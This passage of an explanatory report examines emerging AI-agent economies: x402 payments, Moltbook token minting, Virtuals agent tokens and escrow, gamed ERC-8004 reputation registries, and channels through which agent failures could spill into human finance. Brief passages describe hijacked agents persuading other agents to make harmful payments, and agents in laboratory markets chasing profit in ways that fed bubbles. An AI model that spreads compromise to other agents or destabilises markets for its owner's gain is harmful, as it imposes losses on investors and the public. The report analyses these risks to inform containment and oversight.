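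The median seller on Base earned $2.50 that month, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers took any payment in August. But of the about 1,300 sellers that had received at least ten payments in July, roughly three-quarters were still trading in August. Although some of them may belong to operators paying themselves, their persistence is the best evidence in any of the counts that a small, lasting market exists.

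Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis company, counted more than 138 million payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, according to Grigera Naón. Most of these must be payments that Ling and colleagues had already examined, so the total is not separate evidence of demand. Chainalysis also found that about 90% of the active wallets it tracked received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. That may mean developers have moved from experiments to regular use, although an operator refilling its own wallets would produce the same result. A rival system, the Machine Payments Protocol, started smaller, with about $25,000 in payments in its first few weeks, according to Visa, which contributed to the protocol.

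### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, might seem a likely place for agents to start an economy by themselves. In *Into the mist*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark (2026) asked what would happen once people gave such agents a currency to trade with.

Something like a currency appeared within weeks. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, analysed 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days and found that 62.8% were token operations, mostly "minting". To mint, an agent posts a short line of code claiming, say, 100 units of a new token, and a separate website reads the post and credits the tokens to the agent. On the busiest day, 9 February, 96% of the 371,221 posts were token operations.

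Minting is not trade, because the agent buys nothing from another agent and gives nothing up, although Ayan calls these mints financial transactions. Agents could also send tokens to each other, but the vast majority of the activity was minting. Any later sale of the tokens would have happened on a blockchain outside Moltbook. The boom was brief, and by March the site's daily output had shifted towards ordinary conversation.

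Outside developers, not the agents, created the currency by adapting a system for Bitcoin, and it spread as people configured their agents to take part. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set out their Moltbook agents' beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Some owners leave their agents more freedom than others, and Ayan points out that nobody can tell from the data whether a particular agent acted alone.

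In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell from the timing of posts whether agents were acting autonomously or being prompted by people. Agents on Moltbook normally wake up on a schedule, such as every four hours, but a person can prompt one at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 means regular posting, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and a result above 1 suggests human involvement. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1 and the rest fell in between.

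The site went offline for 44 hours and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand, which gave Li a way to check the method. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were directing them. Regular timing is weaker evidence of autonomy, because an owner can tell an agent exactly what to post every four hours, and a simple minting script would also look autonomous by this measure. The percentages also describe posting in general, so they don't show what share of the token activity people directed.

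### Why no single firm sets the permeability

x402 trade is as open as it is because of many separate decisions. Circle issues dollar tokens, developers put them in their agents' wallets, sellers ask for them, and facilitators relay them. Each choice makes sense for whoever makes it, but none of these parties is deciding how permeable the agent economy should be.

This can leave everyone worse off. Suppose ten firms each run a market for agents, and each can earn an extra $10 million a year by opening its market to money that converts into dollars. Each firm that opens adds $15 million a year to the expected losses from fraud and crashes, which all ten share equally. A firm that opens gains $10 million and bears only $1.5 million of the loss it adds, so it has a reason to open whatever the others do. Once all ten have opened, each gains $10 million but expects to lose $15 million. No firm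 has a reason to close again on its own, because it would give up $10 million to save $1.5 million.

The outcome depends on the size of the losses. If each opening added only $5 million in losses, all ten firms would do better with open markets, and there would be no problem to solve. If part of the loss fell on people outside the ten firms, the firms would have even less reason to avoid opening.

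A few companies have a lot of influence in practice. One facilitator relays 63.5% of the x402 settlements on Base, and nearly all the money is Circle's token, so a change in either company's terms would affect most of the trade. But Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, so payers who disliked one facilitator's restrictions could move to another.

The owner of a venue may have even less control. Moltbook's operators did not design the token system, and a separate website kept the balances. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to *Governance by Design* (2026), and could presumably ban minting posts, but it could not recall tokens that agents had already moved to a blockchain. Many firms would have to agree on common rules. They could possibly negotiate these through the foundation that oversees x402, whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. However,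 several of those companies make their money from payments and would presumably want more of them.

### Is the default large and porous?

Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate design the agent economy will be vast and highly permeable. So far they seem right about permeability, since the one spontaneous economy anyone can measure runs on dollar tokens. But that economy is not vast. TRM Labs attributes $5,000 to $11,000 a month to agents, which is not much more than the roughly $4,000 that changed hands in a week among the 69 employees in Anthropic's Project Deal. Even the upper bound from Ling and colleagues is only about $72,000 a day.

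The activity that the counts can measure shows little sign of steady growth. On Base, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. Growing demand would normally bring in more payers. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that x402 volume fell 93% during 2026. Much of that fall may have involved no loss of customers, because so much of the earlier volume was circular.

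These figures weaken any argument that a large agent economy already exists and needs containing. They don't refute the forecast, which is about the future, and x402 has existed for only about a year and a half. They also leave out purchases made off public blockchains. For example, OpenAI and Stripe have a standard that lets people buy from merchants while chatting with an AI assistant, and outsiders can't count those sales as they can count x402 settlements. If agents' spending grows mainly through channels like that, it may never form a separate economy, because the agents will be shopping with their owners' money.

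## What became of blockchain networks built for AI agents?

Blockchain networks built for AI agents attracted a lot of human speculation, but there is little evidence that the agents trade much with each other. While x402 only moves money that people already have, the developers of these networks also gave agents identities, marketplaces and tokens that anyone could buy. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) cites an estimate that blockchain-based agents were worth $8.6 billion in December 2024. In the most detailed study of the boom, agent tokens later fell an average of 93% from their peaks.

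### What the networks add to a payment system

Virtuals Protocol is a network for AI agents that runs on the Base blockchain. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that developers had launched more than 17,000 agents on it by September 2025. Each agent has a unique blockchain token that serves as its identity and wallet. The network has its own currency, VIRTUAL, and an agent can also have a separate tradable token. For jobs between agents, Virtuals provides a directory and an escrow service, which holds the client's payment until the work is done. Some networks also keep a public record of each agent's reputation.

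Virtuals staff helped write a draft standard for such escrow, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The client locks the payment in a smart contract, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money. If the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline passes, the client gets a refund. *ERC-8183* was meant to protect existing trade. According to *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026), Crapis, Lim and colleagues had seen over $3 million of transactions between agents on Virtuals without escrow, though nobody has audited that figure.

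Escrow is only as reliable as its evaluator. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the draft's escrow code on tasks with checkable answers, in scenarios designed to expose failures. When the evaluator had sole control, the escrow paid for all 12 bad submissions and only 8 of the 16 good ones. When the provider could trigger an automatic check instead, the escrow paid for every good submission and no bad ones.

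Many jobs can't be checked automatically, so Sun and colleagues had AI models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. One model, Qwen3.6 Plus, approved 16 of the 72 poor answers and failed to approve 25 of the 48 good ones. The escrow carried out those decisions exactly, so it would have paid for some bad work and left some good work unpaid.

### How an agent's token goes on sale

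Launching an agent with its own token on Virtuals cost 100 VIRTUAL in 2025. The token first went on sale through a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. *Virtuals*, a guide from that year, gives an example in which the creator spends 2,000 VIRTUAL (about $3,000 at the time) and receives 24.8% of the agent's tokens. At the price after this purchase, all the agent's tokens together are worth 10,600 VIRTUAL.

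These numbers fit a simple rule after deducting the 1% trading tax reported by the crypto news site Forkast. The curve starts with a notional balance of 6,000 VIRTUAL and all of the agent's tokens. After every trade, the balance multiplied by the fraction of tokens left must equal 6,000. The creator's 2,000 VIRTUAL is 1,980 after tax, which raises the balance to 7,980. The fraction left is then 6,000 ÷ 7,980, or 75.2%, so the creator gets 24.8%.

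Suppose a second buyer now also spends 2,000 VIRTUAL. The price has risen, so this buyer gets only 14.9% of the tokens. If the creator then sells everything, the curve pays out 2,877 VIRTUAL after tax, a profit of 877, even if the agent has done no work. The second buyer sells next and gets back 1,044, a loss of 956. The tax accounts for the 79 VIRTUAL difference between the loss and the profit.

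Once buyers have put in 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduates" to a public trading pool on Uniswap, an exchange run by smart contracts. *Graduation*, a page from the agent project VaderAI, valued that threshold at about $63,000. If the same rule holds throughout, the price at graduation is about 64 times the starting price. Virtuals has since changed its launch formats several times, but Bankless reports that the basic one still uses a bonding curve and automatic graduation.

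### Where the boundary lies

When one agent pays another for a job, the payment can stay inside the network, but anyone can buy the tokens, so a person can bet on an agent without hiring it or owning one. The market for VIRTUAL is much larger than any known trade between agents. Lincoln's *Virtuals Protocol Price Reaches $0.56 (VIRTUAL)* (2026), an automated market report, valued all VIRTUAL at about $560 million in August 2026 and put one day's trading at $21.3 million. Exchanges can inflate such volumes, but two days at that rate would nearly match the $44.1 million that x402 moved on Base in 280 days.

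Speculation can also affect agents that do real work. Forkast reports that Virtuals requires users to pay in VIRTUAL each time they use an agent. An agent that charged 10 VIRTUAL would have earned about $15 at the early price and $5.60 in August 2026. It could raise its fee, but it would have to keep raising it as the token fell.

A network doesn't need a tradable token for every agent. According to Coin Bureau, by October 2026 agents could do paid jobs on Virtuals without issuing a token, which would at least prevent speculation on tokens tied to those agents. Coin Bureau also notes that owning an agent's token does not automatically give the holder a share of the business. Some agent tokens now trade against tokenised company shares, which makes the boundary with the human economy more permeable.

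### Who gained and who lost

Yu and colleagues studied the funds managed by 11 agent projects on the Solana blockchain and 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. Seven of the projects used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. The researchers left Virtuals agents out of these calculations because people buy VIRTUAL to trade any of its agents' tokens, which makes it hard to assign their holdings to a particular agent.

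By the end of February 2026, the holders had lost a total of $191.7 million, while the treasuries still had $34.3 million in paper gains. The holders' losses were very uneven. The table shows the three projects with the most wallets, two of which had a net gain, and Aiccelerate DAO, which had the largest loss. Each combined result is the project's average multiplied by its number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Combined result | Median result | Wallets with a loss |
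|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | about −$5 million | −$3.93 | 66.6% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24 million | −$0.01 | 53.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8 million | −$0.19 | 65.8% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$166 million | −$29.69 | 78.1% |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$54 million | | |

The average loss across the 925,323 wallets was about $200, but most wallets lost much less. The median loss was less than $4 in the three largest projects, which had 90% of the wallets, and no more than $30 in any of the 11 projects. Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets but most of the net loss, and one wallet there lost $56.7 million.

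The net figure is also much smaller than the total gains and losses behind it. The most successful 1% of the profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion, and the losing wallets must have lost about $2.4 billion. Yu and colleagues compare this distribution to that of a Ponzi scheme, though they don't accuse the projects of running one.

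The largest results are uncertain because the study used daily balances, which don't distinguish purchases from free allocations of tokens. If a founder received tokens worth $10 million and the price then collapsed, the method would record a loss of nearly $10 million, even though the founder had paid nothing. If the founder sold before the collapse, the method would understate the profit.

The treasuries' gains did not come simply from the holders' losses. Treasuries held other tokens, while holders mostly owned the project's own token, and nothing reliably tied that token's price to the treasury's value. The ai16z token's total value peaked at $2.7 billion, but the treasury never held more than $23 million. The wider crypto market explains only part of the collapse. Solana's own token fell 54% from peak to trough over the period, while the agent tokens fell 93% on average.

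Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. The results are unflattering to their industry, so their affiliations are probably more relevant to how they interpret the results than to the results themselves. They see the losses as signs of an immature market rather than an inherently flawed model. The data cover only one boom and bust, too little to choose between those explanations.

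### Were the agents trading?

Many of the projects people bought into did not trade autonomously. Of ten prominent projects that Yu and colleagues chose from a much larger survey, only three actively traded pooled funds. Two put money into passive strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Even for the projects with public wallets, the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had started each transaction.

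In interviews, the ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said few of its agents were technically advanced. Both teams were describing the models of 2025, so their comments are weak evidence about what current agents can do. They do show that the tokens' prices were far higher than the technology justified at the time.

### Registered agents and working agents

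An agent hiring a stranger needs a way to check who it is dealing with. ERC-8004, a protocol launched in January 2026, is meant to provide this through public registries of agents and of feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) found 173,473 registered agents on three blockchains by 13 May. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. Across all three blockchains, that is roughly 12,000 agents, or 7%.

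Many registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description, and 48% came from transactions that registered several agents at once, as many as 182. Owners may legitimately reserve an identity before the agent is ready, but few who left the link blank ever filled it in. Olas, an older agent network, holds 605 of the Base identities, each linked to a separate service. These entries are more informative than blank ones, but they are not evidence that anyone uses the services.

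The feedback is even less reliable. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it, even without having hired it, and the registry accepts almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to 0. Capping ratings at 100 would not help much, because one top rating would still lift the median agent above 90.

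On Base, submitting a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. Xiong and colleagues traced 90.6% of reviewers on Base to shared sources of funds. Honest users can also share a funder, but the largest groups reused the same scores and labels across many agents. Removing the suspect ratings would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings.

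The protocol's designers expected other services to filter the feedback so that people wouldn't rely on the raw average, but the system they envisaged for rating the reviewers does not exist yet. Better filtering would still not solve the problem of identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that the infrastructure does not necessarily tie an agent to a verified owner, and that a good reputation makes an agent more tempting to exploit. Owners can also transfer these identities, so someone could buy a trusted agent's record and use it for one large fraud.

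### A currency tied to the cost of computing

VIRTUAL's price moves with speculation, and stablecoins follow the dollar. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes an agent currency that follows the cost of running AI models instead. The system would combine each model's median public price across several vendors into an index. If the index rose 25%, a coin issued for $1 could be redeemed for $1.25. An agent with 100 coins could still buy the same amount of computing, whereas $100 would buy only 80% as much as before.

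ClawCoin would be a two-way currency: holders could buy it with dollar stablecoins and redeem it for the same. The main risk is that the reserves stay in dollars while the debt to holders rises with an index of computing costs. Suppose the issuer has $1.2 million in reserves for 1,000,000 coins worth $1 each, and the index then rises 25%. The issuer now owes $1.25 million and can cover only 96% of it. Redeeming half the coins in full would take $625,000 and leave $575,000, which is 92% of what the remaining holders would be owed.

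To prevent this, the design requires reserves of more than 100% and queues redemptions that would breach the minimum. A serious shortfall pauses the system. In a simulated rush to redeem, the system honoured every redemption within five periods after a mild rise in costs, and 92% after a sharper one. When costs kept rising and the reserves grew slowly, it honoured 61% in that time and then paused. Li and colleagues report no involuntary losses among people redeeming coins, but many were still waiting to be paid. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed reserve can't absorb rising costs indefinitely, so someone would have to supply a large buffer or the reserves would have to earn enough to keep up.

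ClawCoin is still a prototype, and the evidence for its benefits comes from small experiments. In one experiment with eight agents, six survived 500 rounds when they used ClawCoin, compared with four when they used dollars. If computing became cheaper, the reserves would be more than sufficient, but owners who converted their agents' coins back into dollars would get less than they had paid.

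## How could trouble among agents reach human markets?

Trouble among agents could reach human markets in at least seven ways, and only two of them require a currency that people can exchange for ordinary money. So far, people who bought agent tokens have had the clearest losses. Central bankers worry more about agents that handle ordinary money, and about many agents depending on the same few models.

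### Conversion and runs

Conversion is the most direct channel. If holders lose confidence in an agent currency, they sell it for dollars, and those who sell last usually get the worst price. Such losses can reach people's savings, as they did when people lost $191.7 million on the tokens of 11 agent projects. However, human speculation probably caused most of those losses, and there is no sign that they began with a failure of trade between agents.

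Agents could also start a run on an ordinary bank. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that they might move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and can raise $1.5 billion in cash immediately. If agents manage a fifth of the deposits and all withdraw them within minutes because of the same rumour, the bank owes $2 billion and must quickly borrow or sell assets to cover the remaining $500 million. Human depositors might withdraw just as much, but more slowly, which would give the bank time to arrange a loan or disprove the rumour.

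Each agent in this example did its job by protecting its owner's money. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also believes agents could cause such problems while working as intended. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, which makes the boundary less permeable from the human side.

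Agents may reach crypto markets before they reach banks. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents' financial dealings to develop first in decentralised finance, where smart contracts provide services such as lending and exchange. Software can use a blockchain wallet there without passing a bank's identity checks. If this is right, the first people to lose money will mostly be crypto investors, and stablecoins will be the main link to the rest of finance.

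### Stablecoin redemptions

A stablecoin issuer typically keeps some of its reserves in assets it can sell quickly, such as Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. If redemptions exceed its cash, it has to sell bills. For example, an issuer with $100 billion in tokens, $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in bills would have to sell $5 billion of bills if holders redeemed 15% of the tokens. A large enough sale would lower the price of bills, which would raise the government's borrowing costs and reduce the value of the bills other investors hold.

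The size of this risk depends on how much agents keep in their wallets, which could be far less than they spend. If agents spent $100 billion a year but kept only three days' spending on hand, they would hold about $0.8 billion, and this issuer could redeem all of it from cash. Agents now spend far too little to force such a sale on their own, but they could speed up a run that people had started, like the runs on some stablecoins in 2022 and 2023. A currency that nobody can redeem would avoid the problem, because its issuer would never have to sell reserves to pay holders.

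### Shared lenders and collateral

A loss can also spread through a lender that does business on both sides of the boundary. Suppose a lender has $100 million in loans and $10 million of its own capital, and must keep capital equal to at least 10% of its loans. It loses $2 million on loans secured by agent assets, which leaves $98 million in loans and $8 million in capital. That capital supports only $80 million in loans, so unless the lender raises more, it must call in or sell $18 million of them. Much of that lending could be to borrowers who have never dealt with an agent.

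The same thing could happen even if the agents' currency can't be exchanged for dollars. For example, the lender might have financed a company that earns dollars by serving the agents' owners, and a crash among the agents could leave that company unable to repay.

Official evidence on this channel mostly concerns companies that build AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes their financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and warns that the resulting connections make stress more likely to spread. In circular financing, a supplier may invest in a customer that then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that AI firms are taking on more debt and that circular financing makes real demand for their products hard to judge. If those firms came to depend on agents' spending, a slump among agents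 could reduce the firms' income and hurt their lenders. Agents' known payments to one another are currently too small for this to matter.

### Demand for computing, chips and electricity

Agents may pay for computing in their own currency, but they run on real computers that other people also want to use. Suppose an agent economy takes 5% of the computing that a provider used to sell to outside customers, and it takes a 10% price rise to make those customers use 5% less. The provider can then charge them 10% more, even if nobody can exchange the agents' credits for dollars. Google's internal auctions, described earlier, had a closed currency but still moved real workloads between data centres.

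If agents' demand keeps growing, data-centre owners also need more memory chips and electricity. New factories and power stations take years to build, so phone makers and households may have to pay more in the meantime. If that demand suddenly falls, suppliers that borrowed to expand still have to repay their loans.

The best evidence for this channel is again about AI as a whole. The Bank of England says AI investment is increasing demand for capital, which may be helping to push up interest rates around the world. A household could therefore pay more for its mortgage because of AI without ever using an agent. But most of that investment is unrelated to trading among agents, so it provides little evidence of how large an agent economy's effect would be.

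### Displaced sales and wages

If one agent buys a contract translation from another for 20 credits, the buyer's owner no longer needs to pay a human translator $200. The human translator loses the same income whether or not the credits can be exchanged for dollars. The owner can spend the $200 on something else, so the economy won't necessarily shrink, but the human translator may struggle to pay the rent or repay a loan.

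Such losses would normally build up slowly, but investors may react sooner. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examines how unevenly markets reprice companies after AI developers announce new agent capabilities. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory, and it measures investors' expectations, which may be wrong about how many sales companies will lose to AI agents. Even so, if those expectations lower a company's share price, its shareholders are affected immediately.

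### Prices and signals that people copy

People can react to an agent market without buying or selling anything in it. If agents' prices imply that a company is about to fail, its human shareholders may sell and its suppliers may demand payment in advance. These reactions could cause the failure of a company that would otherwise have survived. Many people already take financial guidance from AI. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their money. Among the AI users, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations.

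Saxena and colleagues tested how well language models price an asset by repeating a 2008 experiment with AI agents in place of people. Six agents forecast the asset's price over 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Each period's price was the average forecast for the next period plus the dividend, all divided by 1.05.

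This rule makes forecasts partly self-fulfilling. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 63 ÷ 1.05 = 60. If they all forecast 200, the price is 203 ÷ 1.05, or about 193, so their optimism appears largely justified. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

They first ran all six agents on the same model, testing 15 models in turn. Five models formed bubbles, four of them in every run and the fifth in 40% of runs. Another seven formed no bubbles but made systematically biased forecasts. With the last three, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, prices stayed at or very near 60. The people in the original experiment had formed bubbles in five of six markets.

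The researchers then combined six different models in one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, yet the mixed market had a bubble in about half of its 50 runs. Some bubbles appeared after 25 fairly calm periods, so a short trial could have missed them.

The more sensible models did not reliably steady the others. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five agents running the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B, it started by forecasting 60 but soon began to predict what the others would do. It averaged 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. Bubbles also collapsed faster, losing half their peak value in 5.9 periods, compared with 8.6 in an all-Qwen market. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously and made bubbles build more slowly, but it earned only 320 points, so an owner choosing between the two on earnings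 would pick Gemini even though it made the market less stable.

These agents only submitted forecasts. They could not borrow, trade directly or look for outside information, and the researchers tried only one mixture of six models. Some of the more advanced models also recognised the original experiment, although none reproduced its results exactly. This study is good evidence that sensible agents can produce a bubble together, but the 50% figure cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen in a real market.

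Tomašev and colleagues warn that trouble in a permeable agent economy could spill over into human markets. They cite the 2010 flash crash, in which trading algorithms that didn't use language models are thought to have triggered a sudden market collapse.

### Many agents with the same model

A fault in a shared model could cause losses in both economies without anything crossing the boundary between them, so closing the currency exchange would not help. If a sandbox and a bank use the same model for their agents, a bad update might make the sandbox's agents overpay for computing and the bank's agents misjudge loans on the same day.

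A standard formula shows why adding more agents doesn't remove this risk. Suppose there are *N* agents, each agent's loss has a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between any two agents' losses is *r*. The variance of the total loss includes *N* terms of *s*² for the individual agents and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *rs*² for the pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average loss:

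*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

As *N* grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but the first part does not change, so the variance never falls below *rs*². The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss when *s* is 10.

| Number of agents | Unrelated losses (*r* = 0) | Correlated losses (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

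With 1,000 agents, the correlated group is about 17 times as risky as the unrelated one. Increasing the number of agents from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the correlated group's risk. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.05 would help much more, because it would lower the minimum standard deviation from about 5.5 to 2.2.

Nobody knows the correct value of *r* for financial agents, but many firms depend on the same suppliers. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, gives these figures and adds that only about 100 firms completed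 the full survey. Firms can share a cloud supplier without sharing a model, and two firms can give the same model quite different instructions.

### How trouble spreads between linked agents

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) consider two problems together, that agents share models and that they can pass trouble to one another. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own. They state that their numerical parameters are illustrative, so the paper explains how the risk works without estimating its size. The numbers below are also only examples.

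Whether trouble spreads depends on the branching ratio *β*, which is the average number of links per agent (such as shared passwords or tools) multiplied by the chance that trouble passes along each link. If *β* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out after affecting a tiny part of a large group. If *β* is above 1, the outbreak can reach a substantial fraction *S* of all agents, where *S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*).

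If each agent has six links and trouble crosses each link with 25% probability, the ratio is 1.5 and a major outbreak affects about 58% of the agents. If the probability falls to 15%, perhaps because the agents use different software, the ratio is 0.9 and there is no major outbreak. A fairly small improvement in security can therefore make a large difference near the threshold.

Designers can also segment the agents into groups with no links between them. With ten equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one place can affect at most about 5.8% of all agents, even if each agent keeps six links within its group. But an attacker who starts an outbreak in all ten groups can reach 58%. Segmentation also doesn't protect against a fault that every agent has from the start.

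The groups must also be separated to limit persuasion, because a hijacked agent may be able to persuade another to make a harmful payment even if the two share no passwords. Nagaraj and Lee add the branching ratio for persuasion to the technical one. Ratios of 0.8 and 0.4 are each below the threshold, but their sum of 1.2 would allow an outbreak to reach about 31% of the agents. Adding them assumes that a persuaded agent can then spread trouble both technically and by persuasion. If it could only persuade others, these two ratios would not be enough for a major outbreak.

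For faults that all agents share, Nagaraj and Lee look at the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of occurring and costs every agent $100. The expected loss is $1 per agent, but the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is $20 per agent, regardless of the number of agents.

They argue that only prevention can lower this shared risk when the harm is irreversible. Monitoring detects the action after it has happened, and adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a fault they all share. Prevention means removing or restricting the agents' ability to take the action, or making fewer agents depend on the same model. A bank could, for example, stop its agents from making large transfers that it cannot recall.

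The conclusion is sound for irreversible harm, but the model assumes that monitoring comes too late. If a gate holds every large payment for a day, an operator has time to cancel it, so monitoring becomes useful. Nagaraj and Lee allow controls to offset reversible harm, so their argument supports adding delays as well as removing dangerous abilities.

Using different models may not be enough either, because agents with no common fault can still become riskier at the same time if they copy one another under stress. Suppose each agent would lose $10 on its own, and agents ignore one another in calm times. Under stress, they copy one another enough to add half the average loss to each agent's own $10. The average loss then rises to $20, because 20 = 10 + half of 20.

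No experiment has tested whether agents copy each other more under stress, but the available evidence on copying is mildly reassuring. Nagaraj and Lee report a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which agents ignored their own information to follow the crowd in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for human finance professionals. But agents told to maximise profits became more willing to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. How much agents copy may therefore depend on their owners' instructions as well as on the model.

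### What the official assessments say

Officials do not yet see agents as a major source of financial instability, but they expect the risk to grow. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important financial functions. In the Bank's joint survey, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% let agents act within set restrictions. Only 2% gave agents broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. According to 凤凰网, fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and firms such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs did not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

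The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in April that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has said it is probably unrealistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes. The Bank's November report mentions recent incidents that show how hard it is to control groups of agents.

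The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. These practices don't solve the problem of shared dependence, because a firm can follow all of them and still choose the same model as its competitors.

Central banks are trying to study that problem directly. *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, puts AI portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out what makes them act alike and whether they amplify stress. Like the other official work, it concerns agents in ordinary finance, where there may be no separate agent economy to contain.

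### Which channels have the best evidence

The channels below are ranked by the strength of the current evidence that each one works. Conversion comes first because people have already lost money through it. Shared models come second because researchers have measured firms' dependence on common suppliers but have not linked it to a loss that spread from an agent economy. A channel near the bottom could still do the most damage if agents' activity grew.

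| Rank | Channel | Could it work without a convertible agent currency? | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversion and runs | Only through agents that control ordinary money | Losses on agent tokens; warnings about faster deposit runs |
| 2 | Shared models | Yes | Common suppliers and a clear mechanism, but no measured correlation |
| 3 | Copied prices and signals | Yes | Widespread financial use of AI; bubbles in laboratory markets |
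| 4 | Shared lenders and collateral | Yes, if lenders depend on agents' activity | Growing AI debt, with little connection to agent trade so far |
| 5 | Demand for inputs | Yes, if agents use real resources | Possible pressure on interest rates from AI investment generally |
| 6 | Displaced sales and wages | Yes, if agents' services reach people | A plausible mechanism and exploratory work on share prices |
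| 7 | Stablecoin redemptions | No | A clear mechanism, but agents' spending is too small |

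## What did the 2022 crypto collapse show about containment?

In 2022, crypto lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value with hardly any visible effect on stock markets. Nobody had designed a boundary around crypto, and people could exchange most of its tokens for dollars. The losses stayed mostly within crypto because crypto firms had lent mainly to one another. The exceptions were a few banks that held crypto firms' cash, and in March 2023 financial trouble spread both from crypto to banks and from banks to crypto.

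### How TerraUSD lost its peg

Terra was a blockchain with two linked tokens. TerraUSD (UST) was a stablecoin meant to be worth $1, while the price of LUNA moved freely. UST relied on a smart contract rather than a reserve of dollars or government debt, as Liu, Makarov and Schoar explain in *Anatomy of a Run*. The contract would always swap one UST for $1 worth of LUNA, and the reverse. If UST fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for $1 worth of LUNA and keep the 2 cents. Each such trade removed one UST from circulation and pushed UST's price back up.

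This works only while LUNA is worth enough. Swapping 1 million UST creates 20,000 LUNA when LUNA trades at $50, but 2 million when it trades at 50 cents. The new tokens dilute existing owners' shares, so owners who expect many swaps have a reason to sell first. Their sales lower the price, so the next swap creates more LUNA per UST.

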